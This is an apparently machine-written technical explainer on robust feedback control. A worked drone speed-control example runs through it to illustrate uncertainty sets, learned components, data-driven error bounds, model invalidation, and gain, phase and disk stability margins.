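# Robust control for autonomous systems with many sensors, many actuators and learned components

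## What robust control promises and where learning enters a control system

Robust control is the branch of control engineering that designs feedback controllers for systems whose behaviour the designer knows only approximately. A controller is a device or program that reads sensors and sets motors, valves or other actuators so that a machine behaves as intended. Engineers design it using a mathematical model, but the machine always differs from the model. For example, parts wear, loads change and motors respond late. In robust control, the designer bounds these differences and looks for one controller that works for all differences within the bound. The main ideas date from the 1970s and 1980s. Control systems now also include components fitted to data, chiefly neural networks, and these do not always come with the bounds that the older theory needs.

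### A drone that holds its speed

The plant is the physical system under control, including its actuators and sensors. In a four-rotor drone, the plant consists of the airframe, the motors, and sensors such as a gyroscope and a camera. Feedback means the controller compares a measured quantity with its desired value and corrects the difference. A drone is a multi-channel system because changing the speed of one motor alters lift, roll, pitch and heading together. Some plants have far more channels. The mirror of the Keck telescope, an example in Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990), *Feedback Control Theory*, has 36 segments with three actuators behind each, so 108 actuators shape one surface.

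The state of a plant is the list of numbers that, together with the future inputs, determines its future motion. A rigid drone needs twelve: three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. Forward speed alone is enough for a worked example. The drone tilts to push itself forward. Let v be its speed in metres per second and u the push in newtons, and suppose that the drone has a mass of 1 kg and meets 0.5 N of air drag for each metre per second. Newton's law then gives the nominal model, the single description from which the design starts:

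dv/dt = −0.5v + u

Engineers often rewrite such an equation as a transfer function, the ratio of output to input as a function of a complex variable s. In this example, G(s) = 1/(s + 0.5). For a plant with several inputs and outputs, described by dx/dt = Ax + Bu and y = Cx + Du, the lecture slides *Essentials of Robust Control* (2000) give the transfer matrix G(s) = C(sI − A)⁻¹B + D, which has one entry for each pair of input and output.

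Setting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1, gives the frequency response, which describes how strongly and with what lag the output follows a sinusoidal input of frequency ω. For the drone, the strength is 1/√(ω² + 0.25). A constant push of 1 N therefore produces a steady speed of 2 m/s, while a push that oscillates at 10 radians per second changes the speed by about 0.1 m/s per newton. The gain of a component is its largest ratio of output size to input size, which is 2 here. For a stable linear component with one input and one output, the gain is the peak of the frequency response, which *Uncertainty (in) modelling* writes as ‖G‖∞ = sup |G(jω)|, the H-infinity norm. By the small-gain theorem, a loop of stable components is stable if their gains multiply to less than one.

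A controller now sets u = k(r − v), where r is the desired speed and k is a number the designer chooses. The closed loop obeys dv/dt = −(0.5 + k)v + kr. Any deviation dies away at the rate 0.5 + k, so the loop is stable. It settles after a disturbance, and bounded disturbances cause bounded errors. The nominal model sets no upper limit on k, and a larger k makes the drone respond faster and track r more accurately.

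A real drone needs time to tilt, and its sensor readings arrive late. Suppose the push follows the command after a delay τ. The loop gain falls to one at the frequency ω = √(k² − 0.25), and the loop becomes unstable when the delay reaches (π − arctan 2ω)/ω.

| Controller setting k | Settled speed error in a steady 1 N headwind | Delay at which the loop becomes unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 m/s | 0.94 s |
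| 5 | 0.18 m/s | 0.34 s |
| 20 | 0.05 m/s | 0.08 s |

Accuracy and tolerance of error pull against each other, and the nominal model without delay contains no trace of the conflict.

### The form of a guarantee

Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum call a controller robust with respect to a characteristic of the feedback system if that characteristic holds for every plant in a given set. When outside disturbances are included, every robust guarantee means that a characteristic holds for all plants in the set and all disturbances of a given size.

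For the drone, the uncertainty set might contain every mass from 1 to 1.5 kg, to allow for cargo, and every constant delay up to 0.1 s. With k = 5 the loop is stable for all of these plants, so it has robust stability. The lightest drone is the worst case because it reacts fastest, and it remains stable with delays up to 0.34 s. The settled error also stays below 0.2 m/s across the whole set for every steady headwind up to 1 N, a modest example of robust performance. With k = 20 the nominal drone performs better, but the guarantee fails because the set includes an unladen drone with a delay of 0.1 s, for which the loop is unstable.

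Doyle and colleagues write the uncertain plant as y = (P + Δ)u + n, where P is the nominal model, Δ is the unknown error in that model, and n is unknown noise or disturbance. The engineer specifies in advance the sets that Δ and n can belong to. In a linear loop, noise of limited size can reduce accuracy but cannot make the loop unstable. Model error can make the loop unstable because it multiplies the controller's output and is therefore part of the loop.

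The proof covers every system in the set, but engineers must use measurements to judge whether the real machine belongs to it, and no finite number of experiments can settle that question. Doyle and colleagues distinguish the real system from three successive idealisations of it (a physical model, its full equations, and the reduced equations used for design) and conclude that the engineer always takes a "leap of faith" from model to machine.

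A larger uncertainty set is more likely to contain the real system, but designing for it reduces performance. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, gives the example of a motor that swings a flexible beam. The nominal model treats the beam as rigid, and with the first controller, deviations in this model decay at rates of 22 to 49 per second. When the uncertainty set is enlarged to allow for bending, the same controller fails the test for robust stability at frequencies from about 3 to 70 radians per second. For instance, the set contains a beam whose bending moves the tip against the motor's rotation, and a direct calculation shows that the loop is unstable for that beam. A second controller passes the test, but substituting the numbers shows that its loop is the first one slowed down by a factor of exactly 1,000. The example exaggerates the performance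 loss required, because the second controller passes with a factor of several hundred to spare and a faster one would also have passed. There is still a real tradeoff, because a guarantee covers every member of the set, including plants that could never exist. Engineers call a design conservative when it gives up performance to protect against such plants.

### Stability, performance, limits and safety

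People who say that a controller "works" may mean any of four things.

Stability means that the drone's motion settles after a disturbance instead of growing, but it does not specify how far the drone strays first. Performance adds a numerical limit, such as an error below 0.2 m/s in a given wind. For both claims, the calculations above assume that the actuators deliver whatever the controller computes.

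A further claim is that the system stays within its limits at every moment of the motion. If the drone is hovering and receives a command to fly at 4 m/s, the controller with k = 5 computes a push of 20 N, but a tilt limit of 35 degrees allows a 1 kg drone only about 7 N. The linear equation no longer describes the plant during that manoeuvre, so the proof built on it does not apply.

El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, uses the example of an oven to distinguish limits from stability. The limit requires that the temperature never reach 400 °F, and stability requires that it converge to 200 °F. An oven that peaks at 450 °F before settling at 200 °F meets only the stability requirement, and one that stays cold meets only the limit.

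Limits also vary in strength. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes limits that hold at all times, limits that hold with at least a stated probability, and limits that the design only encourages. A design can encourage a limit, for example, by adding a penalty for violations to the objective that the controller minimises, but the penalty alone does not guarantee any bound on the violations.

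Safety means avoiding harm, which depends on the surroundings as much as on the control loop. A drone can hold 4 m/s stably and accurately and still fly into a wall. Engineers usually express safety as limits, such as a minimum distance from obstacles, but these protect only against the hazards they cover. Keeping a set distance from every mapped wall does not protect the drone from an unmapped cable. Safety often requires stability too. El Mabsout gives the example of a self-balancing scooter, which throws its rider if the loop is unstable. Researchers use the term "safe" loosely, and Brunke and colleagues count stability itself among the safety constraints, so a claim that a controller is "safe" needs checking to find out which property its designers proved.

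### How the field arose

Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, invented the negative-feedback amplifier in 1927. His design gave up some amplification to make the output insensitive to variation in the vacuum tubes. Harry Nyquist and Hendrik Bode then developed ways to calculate how close a feedback loop is to instability, mostly for systems with one input and one output. In the 1950s and 1960s, Richard Bellman, Lev Pontryagin and Rudolf Kalman treated control as optimisation. Their methods handled many inputs and outputs at once but relied on an accurate model of the system.

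*Essentials of Robust Control*, a set of slides whose introduction draws on Doyle's lectures, reports that Space Shuttle engineers used the new optimal methods heavily to plan re-entry but mainly kept to classical methods for flight control. It attributes this to the neglect of plant uncertainty. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, trace the move toward robust control to MIT in 1975, after optimal controllers had disappointed in realistic design studies. In one set of simulations, such a controller unexpectedly brought a Trident submarine to the surface in moderately rough seas. Safonov helped make this move, so the history is a participant's. By their account, Doyle showed in 1978 that an optimal controller can have a vanishingly small stability margin, George Zames introduced H-infinity methods to control in 1981, and Doyle named the structured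 singular value, μ, in 1982. It measures how well a control loop tolerates several separate errors at once.

In robust control, the designer chooses one fixed controller that tolerates model error across the whole uncertainty set. Adaptive control reduces that error by adjusting the controller during operation as measurements provide more information about the plant.

### Four places for a learned component

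A learned component is a part of the system whose behaviour engineers fit to data. When Brunke and colleagues reviewed the field in 2021, research on safe reinforcement learning (training a controller by trial and reward) had grown within a few years from tens of publications to more than a thousand. Their review covers learned models and learned controllers, but not learned perception or planning. All four occur in autonomous machines, and each casts doubt on a different assumption behind the robust control guarantee.

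A learned model replaces or corrects the equations of the plant. Brunke and colleagues describe the usual model as the sum of a known part, taken from physics, and an unknown part, estimated from data. The robustness proof assumes that the real plant lies inside the uncertainty set, and this assumption may fail. Suppose that engineers fit the drone's model only to flights with 0.5 kg of cargo. With k = 20, the loaded drone tolerates a delay of 0.12 s, so a delay of 0.1 s looks acceptable. Once the drone drops its cargo, the tolerance shrinks to 0.08 s and the same delay makes the loop unstable. The model may fit every recorded flight closely, and the proof may be correct for the set that the engineers chose, but that set is too small to include the unloaded drone. This problem is older than neural networks. Doyle and colleagues point out that a model should cover everything the plant can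 produce, and that data can never establish that it does. A flexible learned model makes the problem harder to notice, because its error can be very small on familiar data while nothing limits the error elsewhere.

Learned perception turns camera images or other rich sensor data into the few numbers that the controller needs. Classical analysis typically treats a measurement as the true value plus noise of limited size, but this assumption may not hold for learned perception. For example, a downward-looking camera measures how fast the ground moves across the image, and multiplying this by the height gives the drone's speed. If a network overestimates the height by a factor of four, the reported speed is four times too large. The controller with k = 5 then reacts to each change in true speed as if k were 20, and a delay of 0.1 s destabilises the drone. The perception error changes the loop's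 gain, as Δ does, and no bound on the noise n accounts for it. The size of the error may also depend on the scene, in which case the drone's own motion changes it.

A learned controller computes the command itself, so the designer can no longer assume a control law simple enough for the stability calculation. The drone's controller was a single number, k, and one formula gave the delay it tolerated. A neural network is nonlinear, and its effective k, the slope of its output against the speed error, varies with the operating point. A network with a slope of 5 near zero error and 20 at larger errors would pass a hover test in still air. But if a steady headwind held the drone at an error where the slope is 20, small deviations would grow whenever the delay exceeded 0.08 s. Training in simulation also adds uncertainty about the plant. El Mabsout notes that developers often train such controllers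 this way because exploring on the real machine is unsafe and needs too many trials, and that the resulting controllers may fail on real hardware whose dynamics differ.

A learned planner chooses where the drone should go and passes speed commands to the controller. Doyle and colleagues treat commands as outside inputs, like disturbances and sensor noise. This assumes that commands come from outside the loop and stay small enough for the drone to follow. A planner that picks a direction from the drone's current position and camera view closes a second loop around the first, and a stability proof for the inner loop does not cover both loops together. The planner's commands can also be too abrupt. If the commanded speed switches from 4 m/s to −4 m/s as the drone nears a tree, the controller with k = 5 computes a 40 N change in push, far beyond the tilt limit. Designers can place a safety filter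 between the planner and the controller to check each command and change it if necessary, but the filter needs its own model and measurements.

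## Stating what is not known about the system

To build an uncertainty set, an engineer lists the ways the plant may differ from the nominal model and bounds each one.

Sometimes the engineer knows the equation but not the exact value of a number in it. The drone's mass lies between 1 and 1.5 kg, depending on its cargo, so it can be written as (1.25 + 0.25δ) kg, where δ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. This notation separates the largest possible deviation from 1.25 kg, which is 0.25 kg, from the unknown δ.

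Other differences come from dynamics that the nominal model leaves out, such as the flexing of the drone's arms and the reaction time of its motor electronics. *Uncertainty (in) modelling* represents these dynamics by writing the system as G(s) = (1 + W(s)Δ(s))G₀(s). Here G₀ is the nominal model, Δ is an unknown stable transfer function with a gain of at most one, and W is a known weight whose magnitude |W(jω)| bounds the relative error at frequency ω. The weight usually rises with frequency, because models describe slow motion better than fast motion. The phase of W does not matter, since Δ can have any phase.

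Disturbances and sensor noise stay outside Δ and have their own limits, such as 1 N for wind or 0.05 m/s for noise. A disturbance and a model error can look alike in a test. If the engineer gets the drag coefficient wrong by 0.1 N per metre per second, the missing force at 1 m/s looks like a steady wind of 0.1 N. But the missing force grows with speed, so the error belongs in Δ.

### An actuator with a gain error and a delay

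Suppose that the drone's motors may push up to 20% harder than commanded and up to 20 ms late, and that the nominal model ignores both errors. To find the weight, lecture slides by Schuster (2023) take the largest relative distance, at each frequency, between the nominal model and any plant in the set. The worst actuator here has the full 20% of extra gain and, up to 157 rad/s, the full delay τ = 0.02 s. The relative error is therefore

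|1.2e^(−jωτ) − 1| = √(2.44 − 2.4 cos ωτ)

It rises from 0.2 for very slow commands to 0.30 at 10 rad/s, 1 at about 46 rad/s, 1.07 at 50 rad/s and a maximum of 2.2 at 157 rad/s. At that frequency a 20 ms delay is half a cycle, so the motors push in the opposite direction to the command, and feedback strengthens the deviation it should correct.

*Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, turns this into a condition on the loop. Let L be the nominal loop gain, which is the controller's frequency response times that of the nominal plant, and let δ be the relative error at one frequency. The nominal loop is stable, so if the plant changes gradually from the nominal model to the real one, the loop can become unstable only by passing through a point where 1 + (1 + δ)L = 0 at some frequency, or equivalently L/(1 + L) = −1/δ. The loop therefore stays stable for any phase of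 δ if |L/(1 + L)| is below 1/|δ| at every frequency.

Where L is large, L/(1 + L) is close to one for any controller. This is acceptable while the error is below one. Once the error exceeds one, the limit 1/|δ| falls below one, and only a smaller loop gain can meet it. The last column below assumes that L lags by 90 degrees, which is nearly true for the drone at these frequencies.

| Frequency (rad/s) | Largest relative error | Limit on \|L/(1 + L)\| | Largest loop gain allowed |
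|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 3.4 | no limit |
| 50 | 1.07 | 0.94 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 1.85 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 157 and above | 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

The loop gain must already be falling when the error passes one, because the limit drops below one soon afterwards. For the 1 kg drone, this sets an upper bound on the controller setting k, which the nominal model alone did not. The condition holds for k up to about 64. A direct calculation with the worst actuator shows that the loop becomes unstable at about 66, so allowing every phase lowers the permitted k only slightly here.

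Design software usually needs a simple formula for the weight. W(s) = (0.025s + 0.2)/(0.0083s + 1) covers the error at all frequencies, but it lies slightly above the error curve and lowers the upper limit on k to about 60. It also includes actuators that cannot exist, such as some that push 20% too weakly. The choice of nominal model matters more. With a nominal gain of 1.1 and a nominal delay of 10 ms, the relative error does not reach one until 99 rad/s, but the delay complicates the design. In a similar example, *Uncertainty (in) modelling* leaves the delay out of the nominal model, which gives a larger uncertainty set.

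### Collecting the errors in one block

The drone now has an uncertain mass and an uncertain actuator. Suppose also that its speed sensor may read 5% too high or too low. Robust control theory handles these together by cutting each unknown out of the equations and treating it as a separate component with an input z and an output w:

- For the mass, 1.25 × acceleration = push − 0.5v − w₁, where w₁ = δ₁z₁ and z₁ = 0.25 × acceleration.
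- For the actuator, push = command + w₂, where w₂ = Δ₂z₂ and z₂ is the command after it passes through the weight W.
- For the sensor, reading = v + w₃, where w₃ = δ₃z₃ and z₃ = 0.05v.

Stacking the signals gives w = Δz, where Δ is a matrix with δ₁, Δ₂ and δ₃ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Everything outside Δ is known, including the controller, so the uncertain system becomes a known system in a loop with one unknown block of gain at most one. The zeros rule out, for instance, a sensor error that depends on the motor command, and the structured singular value μ takes them into account. The result may still be conservative, because common calculations treat a real number such as δ₁ as complex, which lets an error in the mass shift the phase as well.

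In a multi-channel system, the engineer must also decide where each error enters. In slides on such systems, Schuster (2023) distinguishes relative errors at the plant's input from those at its output, and the two can differ greatly in size. Take a plant with two actuators that have almost the same effect on two outputs:

y₁ = u₁ + u₂ and y₂ = u₁ + 0.9u₂

To raise y₂ by 1 without changing y₁, the controller must command u₁ = 10 and u₂ = −10. If the first actuator produces 20% more than commanded, the outputs become 2 and 3 instead of 0 and 1. This is a 20% error when described at the actuator. Describing it at the output requires a relative error of more than 200%, and the resulting set contains many plants far worse than the real one.

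### From data to a model with an error bound

So far the limits have come from data sheets and physical reasoning. When engineers fit the model to data, they must get the limits from the data too. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, set out a procedure for linear systems of the form

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t)

where x is the state, u the input, w random noise, and A and B are unknown matrices. The controller should minimise the average of a quadratic cost on state deviations and control effort.

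The engineer first runs N experiments, called rollouts, each of which drives the system from rest with random inputs. Least squares then gives the estimates Â and B̂ that best predict each next state. The engineer bounds the distances between these estimates and the true matrices by ε_A and ε_B, then designs a single controller that works for every pair of matrices within those distances.

Dean and colleagues proved a bound for each step. For a system with n states and p inputs, and with noise and inputs of standard deviations σ_w and σ_u, the error in B satisfies

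‖B̂ − B‖ ≤ 16(σ_w/σ_u)√((n + 2p) ln(36/q)/N)

except with a small probability q. The bound on A is similar, but it also depends on how strongly the inputs and noise excite the least responsive direction of the state. If the errors are small enough, the robust controller costs more than the best possible one by at most a fraction proportional to ε_A and ε_B. Quadrupling the number of rollouts therefore halves the bound on the extra cost.

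The constants in the formula are large. The test system of Dean and colleagues has three states, three inputs and σ_w = σ_u = 1. For this system, the formula needs about 1.5 million rollouts to bring the bound on the error in B below 0.1 with 95% confidence, partly because the proof uses only the last step of each rollout. For their simulations, Dean and colleagues used the bootstrap instead. They simulated the fitted model 2,000 times, refitted it to each simulated dataset, and took the 95th percentile of the resulting errors. With enough rollouts, this estimate was about twice the true error, but it is not a proven bound. They recommend the proven bounds for critical systems, where the need for so much data is hardest to accept.

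In 100 repetitions of the experiment, a controller designed as if the estimates from 60 six-step rollouts were exact stabilised the true system only about 80 times, and the design procedure gave no indication that it would fail in the rest. When the error bounds were too large, the robust method failed explicitly, returning no controller. The controller that ignored the errors often performed better than the robust one in the cases that it did stabilise. These were simulations of a linear system whose full state the controller could measure.

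A system with one state shows how uncertainty can make a design infeasible. Let x(t+1) = x(t) + bu(t) with u = −kx. The loop is stable when kb lies between 0 and 2. If the estimate of b is 0.4 with an error of up to 0.5, b may be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.9. No fixed k stabilizes the loop for both signs of b, and when b is zero the input has no effect. With more data the error might shrink to 0.2, and then any positive k below 3.3 works for every possible b.

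Later research qualified the case for robust design. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) cites several proofs that if a learning algorithm keeps collecting data, it can treat its estimates as exact and its performance loss from learning will still grow as slowly as possible. Many such algorithms need a stabilising controller to start. Robust design is most useful at that stage, when data are scarce.

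### Systems that are hard to learn

Dean and colleagues' results suggest that the data requirement grows modestly with the number of states. Tsiamis and colleagues proved that the system-dependent constants in such results can themselves grow exponentially with that number. The growth depends on the controllability index κ, the smallest number of time steps in which the inputs can steer the state to any value. A high index means the inputs reach some states only through long chains of other states.

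Their proof uses two systems, each a chain in which the input enters at one end and every link passes on a fraction c of the signal. The state at the far end does not decay by itself, so the controller must stabilise it through the chain. The two systems differ only in the sign of the last link, and a controller that stabilises one destabilises the other. The learner has to find the sign, but the test signal is tiny when it arrives, and noise at the last state obscures it. For the class of systems whose links are at least as strong as c, where c is below one, any method that fails with probability at most q needs

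N ≥ (1/2σ_u²) · (1/c)^(2κ−2) · ((1 − c)/c)² · ln(1/(3q))

samples in the worst case. With c = 0.5, σ_u = 1 and q = 0.05, that is about 240 samples for an index of 5 and 250,000 for an index of 10.

Tsiamis and colleagues also proved that the requirement is at most exponential in κ when the links are bounded away from zero, so systems with a low index remain learnable even if they have many states. A hovering drone, for example, has twelve states but an index of 4, because the longest chain runs from the motors to the rate of rotation, then to tilt, velocity and position. A long train of loosely coupled parts with a motor at one end would be much harder to learn. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021) had already used the same index to sort systems by how hard they are to identify, without considering control.

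In the 2022 proof, stabilisation is hard because identification is hard. The noise acts on only one state, and Tsiamis and colleagues left open whether noise that excites every state would remove the difficulty. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) shows that such noise does not always remove it. The paper presents systems that can be easy to identify but still need exponentially many samples to stabilise, because two systems with nearly equal matrices and similar recorded behaviour may have no stabilising controller in common. For robust design, this means that even for a very small uncertainty set, there may be no controller that stabilises every system in it.

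### What each error bound assumes

Brunke and colleagues point out that a safety guarantee can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement. The same is true of bounds from data. For example, in steady level flight, a drone's push equals dv + w, where d is the drag coefficient, v the speed and w the force of gusts. Suppose the true d is 0.5, and the drone needs a push of 1.1 N on one flight at 2 m/s and 1.9 N on another at 4 m/s.

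Least squares gives d = 0.49. If gusts are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 N, the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 0.53, and it narrows with more flights. But averaging does not remove an error that repeats. If half the flights were at each speed and every flight at 4 m/s met a headwind force of 0.2 N, the estimate would converge to 0.54, and the interval would eventually exclude the true value.

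Set-membership methods assume that the disturbance never exceeds a stated size, but assume nothing about probabilities. If gusts stay within 0.2 N, the flight at 2 m/s limits d to between 0.45 and 0.65, and the flight at 4 m/s limits it to between 0.425 and 0.525, so d must lie between 0.45 and 0.525. *Controller design for robust invariance from noisy data* (2020) applies the same logic to matrices, and looks for one controller that works for every A and B compatible with the data and the disturbance bound.

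Noisy state measurements make this harder, because the mismatch between model and data then depends partly on the unknown matrix A. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Robust Positively Invariant Sets from Noisy Data* (2026) enlarges the noise set by a factor at least as large as the true system's amplification of the noise. The engineer therefore needs some knowledge of the true system before using the data.

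A Gaussian process fits a whole function instead of a few coefficients. At each point x it gives a prediction m(x) and a standard deviation s(x), which grows with distance from the data. Under the usual bound, the true function lies within βs(x) of m(x) at every point simultaneously, with a chosen probability. The engineer must supply a smoothness limit for the true function, and β depends on that limit. If the function bends more sharply than the limit allows, the bound is not guaranteed to hold.

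A neural network trained in the ordinary way does not provide such an s(x). Engineers can bound its error if they know how steeply the network and the true function can change. Suppose that a network predicts drag force from speed, that it is accurate to 0.05 N at samples taken every 0.2 m/s from 0 to 4 m/s, and that neither its output nor the true force changes by more than 1 N for each 1 m/s change in speed. Every speed in that range is within 0.1 m/s of a sample, so the error is at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.25 N. At 7 m/s, which is 3 m/s beyond the last sample, the same calculation allows an error of 6.05 N, almost all of the 7 N of push available to the drone. Engineers can work out a limit on the network's steepness from its weights, but they have to assume one for the true function, because samples can show that it is at least a certain steepness but cannot rule out that it is steeper.

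With the resulting bound, a robust design can treat the network's error as a disturbance of up to 0.25 N, and the speed error stays bounded if the rest of the loop is linear and stable. Proving that the drone settles also requires a limit on how fast the network's error changes with speed, because that slope acts like a change in the drag coefficient.

| Error bound | Assumption about the plant | Assumption about noise | What can invalidate it |
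|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Linear in the fitted coefficients | Independent, usually Gaussian | A repeated bias |
| Set membership | Equations of a known form | Never above a stated size | One larger disturbance |
| Gaussian process | Smoothness within a stated limit | Independent, with few extreme values | Sharper bends than the limit allows |
| Neural network with slope limits | Steepness within a stated limit | Bounded error at the samples | A steeper change between samples |

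### Sets that are too small or too large

The result may not show that an assumption was violated. Suppose that the drone makes a third flight at 4 m/s and meets a gust of 0.25 N, slightly above the assumed limit of 0.2 N. The push is 2.25 N, from which the set-membership method gives an interval for d of 0.5125 to 0.6125. Combining this with the interval from the earlier flights leaves 0.5125 to 0.525, which is the narrowest interval so far but excludes the true value of 0.5. A controller designed for this set is not guaranteed to work on the real drone, although it may.

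The same mistake can make the actuator loop in the earlier example unstable. With k = 60, the loop is stable for every delay up to 20 ms, even with 20% extra gain, but not for a delay of 25 ms combined with that extra gain.

A cautious engineer might allow for delays of up to 200 ms instead. The largest acceptable k then falls to about 6.6, and the settled speed error in a 1 N headwind rises from 0.017 to 0.14 m/s. If the drone's delay is really 20 ms, the design loses most of its accuracy to unnecessary protection. Widening the range of possibilities further can leave no controller that works for all of them, as in the system whose input might have had either sign, but that failure is at least visible during design.

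### How data can refute an uncertainty set

Data can sometimes show that a set is too small. *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) defines a model as invalidated when no combination of its allowed states, disturbances and noise could have produced the recorded data. If the drone had instead needed 2.5 N on its third flight, d would have to be between 0.575 and 0.675, which does not overlap with the earlier interval of 0.45 to 0.525. The engineer would then know that something in the set was wrong, but not whether gusts had exceeded 0.2 N or drag was not proportional to speed.

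The test does not require a formula for the plant. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) uses samples and a limit on the unknown system's steepness to compute upper and lower bounds on its behaviour, and rejects the model if a new recording falls outside them. Using fewer samples speeds up the calculation without causing false rejections, but it loosens the bounds, so the test rejects fewer wrong models.

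A set that survives is only unfalsified, meaning that the data have not ruled it out. Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan (2025) trace the term to Karl Popper in *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification*. Since data cannot establish the true uncertainty, their optimistic method finds the smallest uncertainty that could explain the recordings, and they prove that more data can never make it smaller. In the drag example, gusts of 0.1 N are enough to explain the first two flights. After the third flight, with its push of 2.25 N, this minimum rises to 0.175 N, still below the 0.25 N that actually occurred.

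More data can narrow the interval for the drag coefficient d while raising the smallest credible limit on gusts. *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (2021) proves that new samples never enlarge the set of models consistent with the data, but it holds the uncertainty description fixed, including the limit on disturbances, whereas Hühnerbein and colleagues let that limit vary.

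The pessimistic method looks for a set that contains every disturbance sequence consistent with the model and the recordings. It has a solution only if the data bound those sequences. Even this set describes only the disturbances during the recording, so a stronger gust on the next flight could fall outside it.

Engineers can make the test harder to pass by holding back some data. *Data-driven synthesis of Robust Invariant Sets and Controllers* (2021) acknowledges that data cannot directly verify the assumption behind its guarantee, but it checks whether some model in the fitted set can explain a separate validation dataset. For the drone's actuator, the simple weight allows a relative error of 1.17 at 50 rad/s. An accurate measurement of 1.3 would show that the actuator lies outside the set. A measurement of 0.8 would be consistent with the set, but only for the motor, battery charge and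 temperature tested.

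## Testing stability when several channels are wrong at once

An uncertainty set is useful only if the engineer can check that the loop is stable for every plant in it. The oldest stability tests measure how far one property of the loop can change before the loop becomes unstable, without using an explicit uncertainty set.

### Gain and phase margins

Suppose the real loop gain is fL, where L is the nominal loop gain and f is an unknown factor that equals one when the model is exact. The loop is on the edge of instability when 1 + fL = 0 at some frequency. The gain margin is the range of positive f for which the loop stays stable. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees, that the loop tolerates when its gain has no error. Engineers usually state gains in decibels, 20 times the base-10 logarithm, so 6 dB is about a factor of two.

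With a delay of 0.1 s and k = 8, the drone from the earlier examples has a phase margin of 48 degrees and a gain margin of two (about 6 dB), since the loop becomes unstable when k reaches 16. These margins just meet the usual flight-control requirement of 6 dB and 45 degrees. *Achieving the Best Compromise between Stability Margins and Disturbance Rejection Performance* (Mansur, Lusardi and colleagues, 2009) traces this requirement to a US military specification and the industry standard that replaced it. The rules allow the margins to shrink by up to half when the engineer evaluates large uncertainties.

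Mansur and colleagues also flew two control designs on a Black Hawk helicopter. One met the standard requirement. The other had its gain margin relaxed to 4 dB, among other changes, and resisted disturbances better. Two pilots found the standard design more natural and predictable, while the relaxed one felt nervous and led them to over-control slightly. The test was small, but it suggests that margins affect an aircraft's handling long before it becomes unstable.

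A margin calculated from a model is only as accurate as the model. Before the comparison, Mansur and colleagues measured the margins of a baseline controller in flight on a helicopter. In roll, the measured gain margin was 7.0 dB, close to the 7.3 dB their model predicted. In yaw, the model predicted 13.2 dB, but the measured margin was 5.5 dB, below the requirement. The yaw prediction was too high because the model left out one of the helicopter's dynamic modes.

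### When gain and phase change together

Real errors rarely change only the gain or only the phase. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) compares measured frequency responses from many hard disk drives with the simple model used for design. The drives match the model at low frequencies, but above a certain frequency they differ from it in both gain and phase. A 45-degree phase margin may be enough for a slow controller on such a drive but too little for a fast one.

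They also construct a loop with a phase margin of 45 degrees and gain limits of 0.2 and 2.1, which meets the usual requirement. Yet substituting numbers into their formula shows that a 10% rise in gain combined with 4.8 degrees of extra phase lag brings the loop to the edge of instability, at about 2.3 rad/s.

This loop has seven states and looks contrived. Seiler and colleagues explain that controllers designed by hand, from graphs, were too simple to produce such a loop. Software that searches over a rich class of controllers can produce one. It may improve both classical margins while making the loop more fragile to joint changes, so the classical margins should not be an optimiser's only robustness requirement.

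### The small-gain theorem

Tests for errors in several channels at once apply the small-gain theorem to the loop formed by the known system, M, and the block of errors, Δ. The loop is stable if M and Δ are both stable and the product of their gains is less than one.

The reason is that a signal shrinks on each trip around the loop. Let d be an outside disturbance that enters at the output of Δ, so that w = ΔMw + d. If M has a gain of 2 and Δ a gain of at most 0.4, then the size of w is at most 0.8 times itself plus the size of d. Rearranging gives

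size of w ≤ size of d / (1 − 0.8) = 5 × size of d

A bounded disturbance therefore produces a bounded response. The argument depends only on the sizes of signals, so it also holds when the components are nonlinear or change over time.

The theorem ignores phase, so it is a poor test for the main control loop. With k = 5 and no delay, the drone's controller has a gain of 5 and its plant has a gain of 2. The product is 10, but the loop is stable. Engineers instead apply the theorem to the loop between the known system and its errors, where they often know nothing about the phase.

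For linear systems, the limit is also exact when Δ can be any stable system of a given gain. Suppose M's gain peaks at 2 at some frequency. Then some Δ with a gain of 0.5 returns a sinusoid of that frequency at the same size and phase, so the oscillation never dies away. Seiler and colleagues show how to build this worst-case error as a system with at most one state. Engineers can then insert it into a detailed nonlinear simulation to see what the failure would look like.

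### Disk margins

To apply the theorem to gain and phase together, Seiler and colleagues write the unknown factor as

f = (2 + δ)/(2 − δ), where δ is any complex number with |δ| < α

These factors fill a disk around f = 1 in the complex plane, with real values of f changing only the gain and the others changing the phase as well. The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop is stable for every f in the disk. Substituting f into 1 + fL = 0 gives δ(1 − L)/(2(1 + L)) = 1, and so

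disk margin = 1 / (largest value of |(1 − L)/(2(1 + L))| over all frequencies)

A disk margin of α guarantees stability when the gain alone changes by a factor of up to (2 + α)/(2 − α) in either direction, or when the phase alone changes by up to 2 arctan(α/2). A disk margin of 0.83 therefore guarantees stability for a phase change of up to 45 degrees or a gain change of up to a factor of 2.4, and for every combination of gain and phase changes inside the disk.

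| Loop | Upper gain limit alone | Phase limit alone | Disk margin | Joint change that reaches instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, k = 8, delay 0.1 s | 2.0 | 48° | 0.57 | Gain × 1.6 with 18° of lag |
| 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10) | 3.6 | 29° | 0.46 | Gain × 1.23 with 23° of lag |
| The seven-state loop | 2.1 | 45° | at most 0.13 | Gain × 1.10 with 4.8° of lag |
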